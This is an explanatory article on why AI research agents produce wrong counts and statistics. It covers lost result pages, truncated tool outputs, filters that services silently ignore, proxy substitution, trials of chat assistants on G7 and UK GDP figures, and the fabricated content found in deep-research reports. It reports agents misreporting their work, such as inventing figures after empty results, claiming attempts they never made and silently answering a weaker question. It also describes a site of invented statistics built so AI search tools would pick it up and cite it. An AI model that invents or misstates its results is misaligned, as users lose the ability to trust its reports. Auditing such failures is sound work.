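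Nasri and colleagues then told the agents to use gget virus, a program they had written to retrieve the sequences. The agent passes the filters to the program, which collects all the pages of results, retries failed requests and keeps a log. Accuracy rose to 92.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and the lowest score among the six systems was 90 percent. Most of the remaining errors came from how agents used the program. Some agents introduced mistakes by filtering the program's results again, and GPT-5.2-pro did not use the program in 25 of 360 runs despite the instruction to do so.

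These figures somewhat overstate what such a program can do. Its developers also designed the test, and they took the correct counts from the web portal whose behavior the program copies. The test checks only the count, so a run that missed one sequence and included a wrong one would also pass. Each database also needs its own program, and writing one is not possible when the items are scattered across news sites and company pages. Luebbert expects that agents may soon manage without such a program, but argues that a fixed program would still be cheaper and easier to audit.

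### How items get lost

The simplest way to lose records is to read only the first page of results. NCBI's data service returns at most 1,000 records at a time, and it holds more than 1.5 million for influenza A. Nasri and colleagues found that agents' low counts were consistent with skipping later pages, stopping partway through a download or failing to combine the pages. (Some agents more often counted too many, because they applied the filters incorrectly. A tool can also discard a filter, as the next section explains.)

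A search can also miss a record because the relevant information is in an unexpected place. One query was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three sequences met all the conditions, but their location field was empty and their region was given only as "Asia". The word "Korea" appeared only in the name of the virus.

Even when a tool returns every record, the model may not receive them all. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, October 2026) measured this loss in an agent that reads detailed records of activity on a Linux computer to find the process that caused a fault. The software that passes tool results to the model cut long results at a fixed number of characters. In 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, or 34 percent. One list near the end of the cut results reached the model in only 4.7 percent of calls, while an earlier list in the same results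 reached it in 99.3 percent. The model had room for more text, since the longest prompt filled less than 6 percent of its context window.

Sehgal and colleagues then replayed 864 recorded results without running the model. Cutting at a fixed length damaged every result over the limit, while a method that took account of the rows damaged none. Only 2.5 percent of the calls in this sample produced results over the limit, so the problem would be easy to overlook. But half of the calls that listed running processes did, and a count depends on this kind of result. In a separate recording from a working system, one result had 33,370 characters, and the limit was 6,000. The model received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second.

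It is less clear how much the cuts reduced accuracy. When the faulty process also appeared in other results, the agent found it in all 15 runs despite the cuts, though it needed 28 percent more tool calls. In the recording from the working system, the agent was right in none of 5 runs with the cuts and 3 of 6 without them, but these are too few runs to settle the question. Cuts probably affect counts more, because a missing recall or clinic often appears nowhere else in what the agent has read.

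The study does not show how often web research agents lose data this way, but other software uses the same design. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven frameworks for building agents. One has a function that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool result, and another removes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters.

Summaries can also cause an agent to miss items. The page-reading tool in WideSearch gives the agent a summary of each page, based on a description of what the agent is looking for. If a page lists 60 items and the summary names only 10, including the best known, the agent can recover the other 50 only by going back to the page. Wong and colleagues do not report how many items the summaries lost.

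Agents also stop too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone on WideSearch, made about seven searches per table and opened fewer than two pages, while people consulted 44 pages on average for a sample of the same tasks. When asked for the economic growth of every country in sub-Saharan Africa, the agent made one search, opened a World Bank page that gave only the regional total, and stopped. It said that it could not provide the table, but it also claimed to have made "several attempts". A table with only the few countries it had data for would have misled the reader more.

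When several agents share the work, one can stop early without the others noticing. In another set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 51 percent of 554 helper agents stopped at exactly their step limit, and 98 returned no findings. The agent that writes the final answer cannot tell whether a helper that returned nothing found nothing or failed to report what it found.

On long tasks, an agent can also lose track of what it has found. Zhang and colleagues built SearchOS to keep a separate record of which cells are filled, missing, uncertain or unreachable, so that the agent doesn't have to reconstruct this from a long search history. The record helps with gaps in known rows, but they acknowledge that it cannot show whether the list of rows is complete. If the three Fresno clinics were the only rows and every cell were filled, the record would show 100 percent even if the agent had missed other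 clinics. Estimating how many items are missing requires other evidence, such as a second independent search, which the worked audit later uses.

### Why missing records distort rates

Missing records make a count too low, but a rate can still be right if the missing records resemble the ones the agent found. If the agent finds half of the software recalls and half of all other recalls, its total is half what it should be, but the software share is correct.

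In Fresno, the clinics the agent found differed from those it missed. It found three of the six, including the only one open on Saturdays. The true share open on Saturdays was 17 percent, but the table would have shown 33 percent even if every cell had been correct. Incorrect Saturday hours for a second clinic in the table raised the figure to 67 percent.

When all the records found are correct, the error in a rate is:

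reported rate − true rate = share of records missed × (rate among records found − rate among records missed)

For the clinics, without the wrong cell, this is 0.5 × (33 percent − 0 percent), or about 17 percentage points. The formula also implies that high coverage limits the error. If an agent misses 2 percent of the records, the rate can be off by at most 2 percentage points, however unusual the missing records are.

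In an invented example, there were 60 infusion pump recalls in a year, and the FDA publicized 20 of them. Software caused 12 of the publicized recalls and 8 of the other 40, so the true software share is 20 in 60, or 33 percent. An agent that relies on news searches finds all 20 publicized recalls and 10 of the others, 2 of which were caused by software. It reports 30 recalls and a software share of 14 in 30, or 47 percent. If the buyer later learns that the agent found only half the recalls, doubling the count gives the correct total of 60, but the share stays at 47 percent because both parts of the fraction double.

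In a random sample of 30 recalls, the software share would differ from 33 percent only by chance, and the buyer could calculate a margin of error. That margin would be misleading if applied to the agent's 30 recalls, because it does not account for the difference between publicized recalls and the rest.

Missing items can also distort trends over time. Suppose there were 50 recalls in each of two years, but older records are harder to find, so the agent finds 30 from the first year and 45 from the second. It would report a 50 percent increase where there was none, even if every recall in its table were real and correctly dated.

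## Experiments on tools that fail without an error message

Sometimes a data service ignores part of an agent's query, returns the wrong records and gives no sign of a problem. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests when this happens with commercial services that agents use as tools. It starts with four queries for vice presidents, sent to a service that finds people by job and employer.

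| Job level filter | Company size filter | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

The service's term for this job level is "vp", and its format for the range from 51 to 200 employees is "51,200". The second query used the full job title and returned no results, which wrongly implied that no company of that size had a vice president. The third used a hyphen in the range. All four queries returned the standard success code and no error message.

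The third and fourth counts are identical, which shows that the service ignored the hyphenated range. The fourth query had no size filter, so it counted vice presidents at companies of every size. A working filter would have removed most of them, as it did in the first query. The third count is almost six times too large, and it is more likely to mislead a reader than the zero because 160,884 vice presidents sounds possible.

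### Testing a filter with three queries

Li and colleagues automated this comparison. For each filter, they sent one query without it, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a hyphen in place of a comma. They then compared the number of results and the first five records.

| Result of the altered query | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error message | Honest error |
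| Same as with the valid value | The service understood the altered value |
| Empty, although the valid value finds records | False empty result |
| Same as with no filter | Ignored filter |
| Anything else | The service read the value as something different |

The test works only if the valid value changes the result. Otherwise, an ignored filter looks the same as one that every record passes. The researchers dropped 42 of 135 fields for this reason. Some of those fields may ignore every value, in which case silent failures are more common than the results suggest. The researchers also sent each unfiltered query twice, because live counts can change on their own. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between the two calls.

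The researchers scored 219 altered queries to services from 27 companies, and the services interpreted 47 correctly. Each service has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields in a query. For the other 172 queries, the outcome depended on how the service published its rules. All 111 queries produced an error message where the schema stated the legal values or the format, but 44 of 61 failed without one where the rule appeared only in a sentence written for people.

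The 0 in 111 result is weak evidence about the services themselves. Li and colleagues sent their queries through Monid, a platform that gives customers access to many data services and checks each query against the schema first. That check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those queries never reached the service. The result shows that an automatic check works when it has a rule to enforce. It also makes platforms like Monid look useful, and Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

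A few companies had a large effect on the 44 in 61 (72 percent), so it is not a good estimate for data services in general. Three companies account for 35 of the 64 silent failures in the paper's breakdown by company, which apparently includes tests that the researchers later excluded.

Services outside Monid have the same problem. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent queries with a plausible but wrong filter name to 15 public data services, most of them scientific databases. Ten returned the unfiltered count without a warning. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. GBIF, a database of species sightings, returned 31,660 instead of 11,681. A user might question the ChEMBL count but would have little reason to question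 GBIF's. The other five services rejected the wrong name, including the FDA's data service, openFDA, so an agent using it to count pump recalls would at least have known about this mistake.

### What agents do with a wrong result

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary requests, such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. The service they had to use accepts "hr" as a department but not "human_resources". Its description of the field gives only one example, "executive", out of about 18 accepted values. In all 88 attempts, the models sent a value the service did not accept. For two other fields, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, only 9 of 178 attempts failed.

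In a further experiment, the agents saw the results, could search again, and then had to answer the user. Ninety-four runs ended on an empty result. The agent tried again in only 11 of them, and none of the 11 recovered. One agent looked for information security staff under "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted value was "it". Another removed the department filter, got a count of 42,619,384 people that answered a different question, and then tried "technology".

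In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without any caution. In 12 percent it gave an invented figure. One agent wrote that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies, although its search had returned nothing. Most answers included some caution, for example that the filter might need a different value. But the user usually can't see the filter and is less likely than the agent to find the right value.

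These percentages are approximate. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers told it that a vocabulary mismatch had caused the empty result, which may have made it more critical. They published its labels but do not report checking them against human labels. The runs also covered only a handful of questions. However, the retry counts do not depend on the judge, and in runs where the service returned real records, the models did not claim that nothing existed.

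A larger experiment suggests that agents invent values mainly when a tool fails without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated tools that never returned a usable value. They counted how often the model presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. With typical instructions, it never did so when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate was 8 percent for empty results and 45 percent for results with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]". Repeating "[REDACTED]" as if it were the answer also counted. Because the model is from 2025 and the tools were simulated, the difference between reported errors and reported successes is more informative than the exact rates.

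Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by instructing the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. A user could add a similar instruction to any request. It probably would not help when a tool ignores a filter, because the agent still receives a number that looks usable.

Dip and colleagues tested how models handle tools that fail without an error message, using a catalog of 400 invented records and a search tool with planted faults. When there was a fault, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74 percent of runs on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89 percent. A general instruction to be cautious made almost no difference to the open-weight models.

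A checking program can catch many of these faults by repeating a query with the filter reversed. Suppose a database holds 60 recalls, and an agent asks for those caused by software. The program then asks for the recalls *not* caused by software. The two counts should add up to 60, but if the service ignores the filter both times, they add up to 120. The check requires every record to have a value, because recalls with no recorded cause could make the total fall short even if the service worked correctly.

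Agents often reported the count even after they received a message that it had failed this check. The open-weight models were still wrong in 70 percent of runs, though GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate fell to 11 percent. Allowing the open-weight models to answer that the count could not be determined lowered their error rate to 18 percent. The most reliable method was to withhold the failed count from the agents, which left 1.7 percent of answers wrong. But only 2.4 percent were correct, because the agents almost always said that they could not determine the count.

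All these rates come from runs with a fault, so they do not measure how often an agent's counts are wrong in ordinary use. With correct documentation, the three GPT-5.6 models gave the right count every time on nine real databases. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the same models were wrong in 58 percent of runs.

### Proxy substitution

An empty result gives an agent some reason to look again, but in proxy substitution the search works normally and returns data for a different question. This often begins when a source does not seem to offer exactly what the user asked for. The agent uses the nearest value or field that works, then describes the result in the words of the original question. Every record can still be real and every figure copied correctly.

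Li and colleagues found a clear case on a service that lists cars for sale. They asked models for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that a manufacturer or dealer has inspected and guaranteed. The service accepts the value "cpo" for these cars, but its documentation describes the field only as "Vehicle condition: used or new". In all 23 requests, the models searched for used cars instead. The service returned 21 plausible listings. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, because the agent weakens the request to something the documented values can express. If a site had 400 used cars, 60 of them certified, an agent that counted this way would report 400 certified cars.

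The three-query test cannot detect this error, because "used" is a valid value, the service applies it correctly, and the results differ from those of an unfiltered search. Searching for all cars that are not used would not help either, because the two counts would add up to the right total. Both tests check whether the results match the query, and here they do. The query itself does not match the user's question, and a program can detect that only if it knows what the user meant.

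The study's own scoring may have missed a similar error. On the service that accepts "hr", the researchers found only three values for job level: junior, senior and executive. When asked for vice presidents, the models sent "executive" in 20 of 22 calls, which the researchers scored as correct use of the documented values. But a count of executives presumably includes chief executives and other senior managers, so it would overstate the number of vice presidents.

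Dip and colleagues give a rough idea of how many errors get past mechanical tests. They reran the final query behind each of 60 wrong counts that agents had obtained from real databases despite other checks. Querying for the opposite would have caught 8 of them. In another 14, the agent dropped one of the user's two conditions. In the remaining 38, the query was consistent but didn't match the question, for example because the agent searched for a word anywhere in a record instead of in a particular field. These cases come from a test with misleading documentation, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

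An auditor therefore has to compare the query in the agent's log with the question, and can do this by looking for each condition of the question in the query. For "certified pre-owned cars for sale near 90210", the query might contain the postcode and the condition "used", but nothing that means "certified". If the log does not store the query, the auditor cannot make this comparison. Checking the listings against their web pages would not be enough, since each one is a used car for sale in the area.

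An agent can also substitute a different quantity after a check blocks its first attempt. In one of Dip and colleagues' tests, agents had to count wildlife observations up to a certain date, but the documentation gave the wrong date format. After the software withheld the unfiltered count, one model filtered by year instead. That filter worked, but the model gave three wrong answers this way. A log of the failed attempt would be a useful warning, because the failure gives an agent a reason to substitute something easier.

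### Swapped measures in data analysis

Agents also substitute one quantity for another when they analyze data they already have. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 210 tasks using the records of a simulated food delivery company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8 percent. The researchers, who work for a company that sells data agents, report that models often analyzed the wrong quantity. The low score also reflects other difficulties, such as forecasting and finding fraud.

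The substitute can even come from a file that the agent created. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* by Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) describes agents that ran a chemistry simulator and answered questions about its results. When the simulator saved its report as a file, three GPT-5 models did not open it in 42 to 60 percent of runs, and mostly used shorter files that they had defined themselves. Those files usually held the right quantity, with more digits than the report, but in some runs they held a different quantity, such as the logarithm of a chemical's activity, and the agent answered with that. Agents that were told to answer from the report almost always opened it.

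It is harder to say that an answer is wrong when the question has two reasonable meanings. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, use the example of an average rental price per day for films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices is:

($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00

Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives a different result:

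$6 / 4 days = $1.50

All four models in the study gave the first kind of average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol did not mention that there was a choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did, but only Sonnet also gave the second figure. Across 204 such requests, the models mentioned the choice in 38 to 70 percent of cases, even though they had been instructed to state their assumptions and provide alternatives.

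A model may count recalled products or recall events without reporting which it chose, and the user cannot tell from the number. Such a choice is proxy substitution only if the user meant the other quantity. When a model left out one of the two calculations, it could usually do that calculation correctly if asked directly (in 72 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model). A user who suspects that a term is ambiguous can therefore ask for each version separately.

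### Listing the legal values

Li and colleagues repaired the department field by adding its legal values to the schema. Silent failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The change also stopped the semantic downgrade, because "cpo" was now in the list. The agents still sent a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls, but a platform that checks queries against the schema can reject those and return the legal values. Users cannot change a service's schema, but they can paste the list into their request, which should help because the models mostly followed lists written in ordinary text.

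In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Each question named the right dataset, but the agent still had to choose the filters for population, measure and unit. Without further help, 65 percent of the programs that ran gave an answer that failed at least one check. When Necula supplied a card listing the dataset's codes and their meanings, answers with wrong filters fell from 39 of 90 to 4 of 90.

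Some of the failed answers may still have contained the right number, since Necula also required the correct filters, layout and unit. The share of fully correct answers rose from 28 to 51 percent with the card, and to 77 percent when the agent could make up to three attempts. It made no difference whether the agent saw the error messages from its failed attempts or received the same request again. An error message can show that a program crashed, but a program can use the wrong population without producing one. Even with three attempts, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave an answer that failed a check.

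A list of legal values also cannot help if none of them means what the user asked for. One of Li and colleagues' requests was for engineers, but none of the department values they found means engineering. An agent restricted to that list must choose a value like "it" or "product", or tell the user the service cannot answer the question. The repair test checked whether the service accepted and applied the value, so some of its 89 successes may be searches for a different group of people.

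## Trials of deployed assistants on official and planted statistics

To test AI assistants, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked for annual growth in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, from 2018 to 2025. The request named the source, the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Growth rates for large economies should be among the easiest statistics for an AI system to report, because official bodies have already compiled them. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini often gave figures that looked reasonable but were wrong. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes the test's design and ChatGPT's results.

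| How the team entered the request | Times | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the *Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably refer to individual figures, since 34 percent of ten tables would be 3.4 tables. A full table has 56 figures (one for each of seven countries in each of eight years), so at 17 percent correct, an average table had about 10 right and 46 wrong.

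ChatGPT scored lowest when it had the source, but this is weak evidence that the source made its answers worse. Within one conversation an assistant can copy its earlier tables, so five requests may provide little more evidence than one. A lucky first table could also explain why ten requests in one conversation scored twice as high as ten requests in separate conversations. The separate conversations are the best guide to what a user who asks once would get.

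The models in the test are at least a year old, and current ones may do much better, although in December 2025 the IMF's chief statistician described the same failure in leading models, even when they had the source. The tested models were also chat assistants answering a short request, not research agents working through many sources. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) adds that most of the figures were close to the right ones. Old data may partly explain the small errors, because the IMF revises its figures from one issue to the next, and a table copied from an earlier issue would be slightly wrong in many places.

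### One question about 1973

A smaller British trial gives a better idea of where such errors come from, because its write-up lists every answer. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data scientists asked chat assistants and search tools how much the UK's gross domestic product (GDP) changed in each quarter of 1973. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), published that October, compares the answers with the current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). These are some of them, in percent:

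| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google's search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 (also 3.4) | 3.7 (also 13.2) |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek website | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
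| Llama 3.1, first of four attempts | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Most of these products could run a web search before answering, though the DeepSeek website gave no sources. Llama 3.1 ran on a local computer without web access, so it had to answer from its training data. None appears to have been a research agent that spends many steps on a search. One question and a few attempts per product are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, but several of the wrong answers have an identifiable cause.

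ChatGPT took its figures from an outdated ONS page. The ONS had since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 percentage points each, but it left the old page online at an address that differs from the current page's only in its last part. A reader who followed ChatGPT's link would have found an official page with the same figures. The data scientists suspected that Copilot's first answer also came from an outdated page. It cannot have been the same page, since Copilot's figures differ from ChatGPT's in all four quarters.

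Google's summary looks far worse, but it probably answered a different question. Multiplying the four ONS changes together gives the growth over the whole year to the fourth quarter:

1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

This is growth of 3.7 percent, the first of the two figures Google gave for that quarter. The summary therefore seems to have compared at least one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. That is proxy substitution if the user wanted the change from the previous quarter, but the request ("quarter by quarter for 1973 what is the GDP percentage change") could mean either.

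Claude found the right ONS page but retrieved only the annual figures, because the quarterly ones were behind a button. It declined to answer, which was right given that the page did not display the data. Interactive tables caused similar trouble in DeepSynth.

In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Jaan Nellis, one of the data scientists, blames the errors mainly on searches that picked old pages. That explanation fits ChatGPT's answer but not Google's. Perplexity's figures are too far from both ONS versions for a small revision to explain them. Nellis also noted that Google's chatbot and search summary gave consistent answers by September, so the products had changed within about three months.

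Answers from memory can look plausible because a model may start from a rough total. The data scientists also ran a small version of DeepSeek without web access and printed its reasoning. It recalled annual growth of about 5 or 6 percent, made up quarterly GDP levels, and arrived at changes of 4, 3, 5 and −2 percent. It gave their sum as about 6 percent, though the correct sum is 10. DeepSeek labelled the figures as hypothetical in its answer, but a user or program that copied only the numbers would lose the label.

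### Near misses and repeated answers

People usually notice a wrong figure because it conflicts with something they already know. They would notice a table that gave UK growth as 49 percent, but not one that gave 5.0 percent instead of 4.9. They would also miss the errors in Copilot's first answer, which has the right sign in every quarter. Simple automatic checks have the same weakness, since a rule that rejects impossible values or sudden jumps catches only errors large enough to cross its threshold. Kroese argues that this makes plausible errors more dangerous than wild ones.

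A plausible error can still change the conclusion. By a common rule of thumb, a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. In the ONS figures, GDP falls in both of the last two quarters of 1973. In DeepSeek's online answer, it rises in the third quarter and falls only in the fourth. Neither series looks odd to someone who does not know the period, but only the ONS figures show a recession by the end of the year.

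Repeating a question can reveal errors, but it can't confirm that an answer is right. If two runs give different figures for the same question, at least one is wrong. More generally, the share of runs that are right can't exceed the share that give the most common answer. Llama 3.1 gave a different set of figures in each of four attempts, so at most one set could have been right, and none was.

Agreement between runs proves much less, because the runs can share a cause of error. Suppose an assistant opens the outdated ONS page in nine of ten runs and the current page in the other. Nine answers will be 5.0 percent and one will be 4.9 percent, so a user who takes the most common answer will be wrong. Repeating the question reveals errors that vary from run to run, but not those that come from the same page, the same misreading of the question or, as with GPT-5.5's virus counts, the same faulty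 search.

### StatGPT: letting the database supply the figure

In the IMF's alternative, StatGPT, a language model translates the user's ordinary-language question into a query in SDMX, a standard format that statistical agencies use to label and exchange data. Such a query could specify the country, measure, frequency and period. The software sends it to the agency that holds the data, and the agency's database returns the published values.

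This design avoids several of the errors in the two trials because the model does not recall figures from memory, choose between web pages, or read numbers out of a long PDF. Tebrake and colleagues state that users receive the exact published figures every time. According to the Market Research Society, however, a language model writes the answer from the returned data. It could therefore in principle miscopy a value unless the software inserts the figures directly.

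A database can also return exact figures for the wrong series. If StatGPT interpreted the 1973 question the way Google's summary seems to have done, it could return the correct figure for growth on the previous year. Many series can fit a single request. For growth and inflation indicators for the G7, the slides in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) list 20 possible sources, from the IMF to national statistics offices, and many candidate measures, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and several price indexes.

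Models seem to have serious difficulty with this choice. In Necula's experiment, an agent with the right Eurostat dataset often picked the wrong filters. Tebrake and colleagues call for better metadata, the descriptions attached to each series, partly for this reason. They also suggest that users of ordinary assistants ask about the general topic first, then settle on a dataset, and only then request the figures. Users can check the choice at each stage if the assistant gives the full name of the series.

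Outside tests would help establish how often StatGPT picks the right series. The two British data scientists had seen only demonstrations when they wrote their report, and StatGPT was not connected to the main UK data services. The approach works only where an agency already publishes the statistic in a database that StatGPT can query, so it would not help someone who needs a count that nobody has compiled.

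### Fifty thousand pages of invented statistics

An assistant that searches the open web can also find made-up statistics. In *Publish stats, get cited*, Yesilyurt (2026) describes an attempt to measure how far such figures spread. In March 2026 he bought a new domain, stateglobe.com, and filled it with about 50,000 pages of statistics that GPT-4.1 had generated in a day. The pages covered topics such as online advertising, social media and e-commerce in 200 countries, and he checked none of the numbers. The whole site, including 15,000 list articles he added later, cost about $50.

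Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells tools to companies that want to appear in AI answers. His account is on Peec AI's marketing blog, and dramatic results are good publicity for the company. His accounts also differ in their details. In an earlier post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), he reported 60,000 pages and said he used GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper version of the model. Each page had five key statistics, so the site may have held several hundred thousand invented figures.

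The site appeared in Google's results at first but almost disappeared from them after two updates to the search engine. ChatGPT kept opening the site's pages. By October, Yesilyurt had several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

| Evidence | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Page requests from ChatGPT-User | about 72,000 in 30 days | ChatGPT opened the pages |
| Visits that came from ChatGPT | over 10,000 in seven months | People followed links in ChatGPT |
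| Other sites with links to the domain | over 330, including Shopify, DHL and Bluehost | Writers or their software treated the site as worth linking to |
| Rank on a few tracked questions | second, behind the data company Statista | The site appeared in some answers |

ChatGPT-User opens pages for ChatGPT while it is answering someone, so its requests are more relevant than those of GPTBot, OpenAI's general web crawler, which made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. Anyone can disguise a program as one of these bots, so in March Yesilyurt checked the visitors' IP addresses against the ranges that OpenAI publishes. The October figures come from Cloudflare, which hosts the site.

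A page request does not prove that an invented figure reached a user, because ChatGPT may open several pages for one answer and use only some of them. The 10,000 visits are better evidence, since people can hardly follow a link that ChatGPT has not displayed, but a displayed link does not show what the answer took from the page. To measure use, an auditor would have to save the answers to a fixed set of questions and search them for the site's figures. Even a match could be a coincidence, because a model invented the figures and another model might guess the same ones.

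Yesilyurt also found the figures in work written by people. In a French version of the account, *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026), he lists an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report from a Canadian community of influencers. In *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, Cornelißen (2026) objects that Yesilyurt does not identify the study or the financial group precisely, and that outsiders cannot check his traffic data. The writers may also have found the site without ChatGPT, for example through Google in the site's first weeks.

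The trial was somewhat unfair to AI systems. Yesilyurt put a notice on the home page that the site was an experiment, but he encoded it so that people could read it in a browser and crawlers could not. People who arrived at another page might also have missed it.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) adds some support for this result. It reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited the concept in their answers within a week. The researchers had much less success planting false information on other topics.

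### When the cited source is wrong

A figure can match its cited source exactly and still be invented. If an agent copies a number from stateglobe.com, the number is not a fabricated record in the sense used so far, because the agent did retrieve it. Its log would contain an ordinary search, a page visit and a correctly copied value, and a support check would pass because the figure is on the page. *The AI Slop Loop*, by lilyraynyc, gives a real example in which Perplexity described a Google search update that never happened. Both pages it cited supported the description, but both were AI-written and invented.

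The auditor therefore has to trace a number beyond the cited page to whoever collected the data. Cornelißen suggests asking who produced the number, when, and by what method. A real survey of advertising budgets in Brazil would have a sample and a date of fieldwork, whereas a generated page has only the number and perhaps the name of another website.

Finding the same figure in several places does not verify it. If a bank's research note, an academic article and a business magazine all took a number from stateglobe.com, a later agent could cite three respectable sources for a number that came from one invented page. Yesilyurt calls this process "citation laundering", because each new citation makes the number look more trustworthy. The auditor should therefore count independent origins rather than citations. Similarly, nine runs of an agent can agree because they all opened the same outdated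 page.

Invented sources can also add false rows to a dataset. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, ProPublica reporter Elliott (2026) describes finding a fictional website for a legally registered company. The website presented the company as a multinational oil storage business, and AI-generated search answers added to the confusion. An agent compiling a list of oil storage companies could include this one, and a check against the company register would confirm that it existed. The phone numbers were a better clue that the business was fictional, because they also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office.

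## Close reading of agents' reports and logs

A fabricated record is one the agent made up itself, unlike a made-up number it copied from a site like stateglobe.com. Checking whether a number is correct does not show where it came from, because an agent can invent a correct number by luck or retrieve a wrong one. Researchers have looked for fabricated records in finished reports, citations and logs. Their percentages differ partly because they count different things.

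### Invented content in finished reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the phone maker Oppo, is the broadest reading of finished reports. It covers about 1,000 reports by agents such as Gemini Deep Research, Perplexity Deep Research and Kimi K2. The agents worked on FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items that describe what a good report should contain.

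The team also drew up DEFT, a list of the ways the reports failed. It used five language models from different companies to identify and name failures in records of the agents' work. The team merged similar names, which left 51, and grouped these into 14 categories. Three human experts labeled samples of the records in three rounds and spent about five hours after each round resolving their disagreements. The categories covered every failure in 36 records from two agents that the team had set aside.

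Invented content was the largest category, at 18.95 percent of all errors. It includes made-up data, methods, sources and case histories that look professional. Failure to gather enough outside information was second, at 16.30 percent.

These are shares of errors, so they do not show how many reports contained something invented. The team's scores allow a rough estimate. It turned the number of errors E in an agent's 100 reports into a score:

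score = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°)

In the writing stage, Kimi K2 scored 20.28, corresponding to 87 errors, and Gemini scored 89.80, corresponding to 29. The twelve agents averaged about 78 errors. About half of the errors at this stage were invented content, and the rest were problems such as format and repetition, so roughly four reports in ten may have contained invented content. This is not an estimate for current products, because the agents date from 2025 and the tasks were demanding.

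The best-known example is an essay by Kimi K2 about three investors. It reported that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, had an audited return of exactly 30.2 percent a year from 2003 to 2023. The Oppo team judged the figure "likely fabricated" because a private investor's returns are generally not public. The inference is reasonable, but Kimi K2 could also have found the number on an unreliable website.

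The same kind of inference went wrong in the paper's example of a failure analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro read an agent's report about add-ons for Obsidian, a note-taking program, and listed "Obsidian Bases" as invented software. But Bases is real and appears in Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) as an early beta in May 2025, and Obsidian released it to the public that August. Gemini also dismissed two events dated July 2025 as false events in the future, presumably because its training data ended earlier. A model that relies on memory to judge what exists will sometimes mistake something new for something invented.

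One bad example does not show that the 18.95 percent figure is wrong, but the team's reliability check would not have caught this kind of mistake. In that check, human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well on whether errors concerned reasoning, retrieval or writing (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The check did not test whether content the model labeled as invented was in fact invented.

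### Claims that their citations do not support

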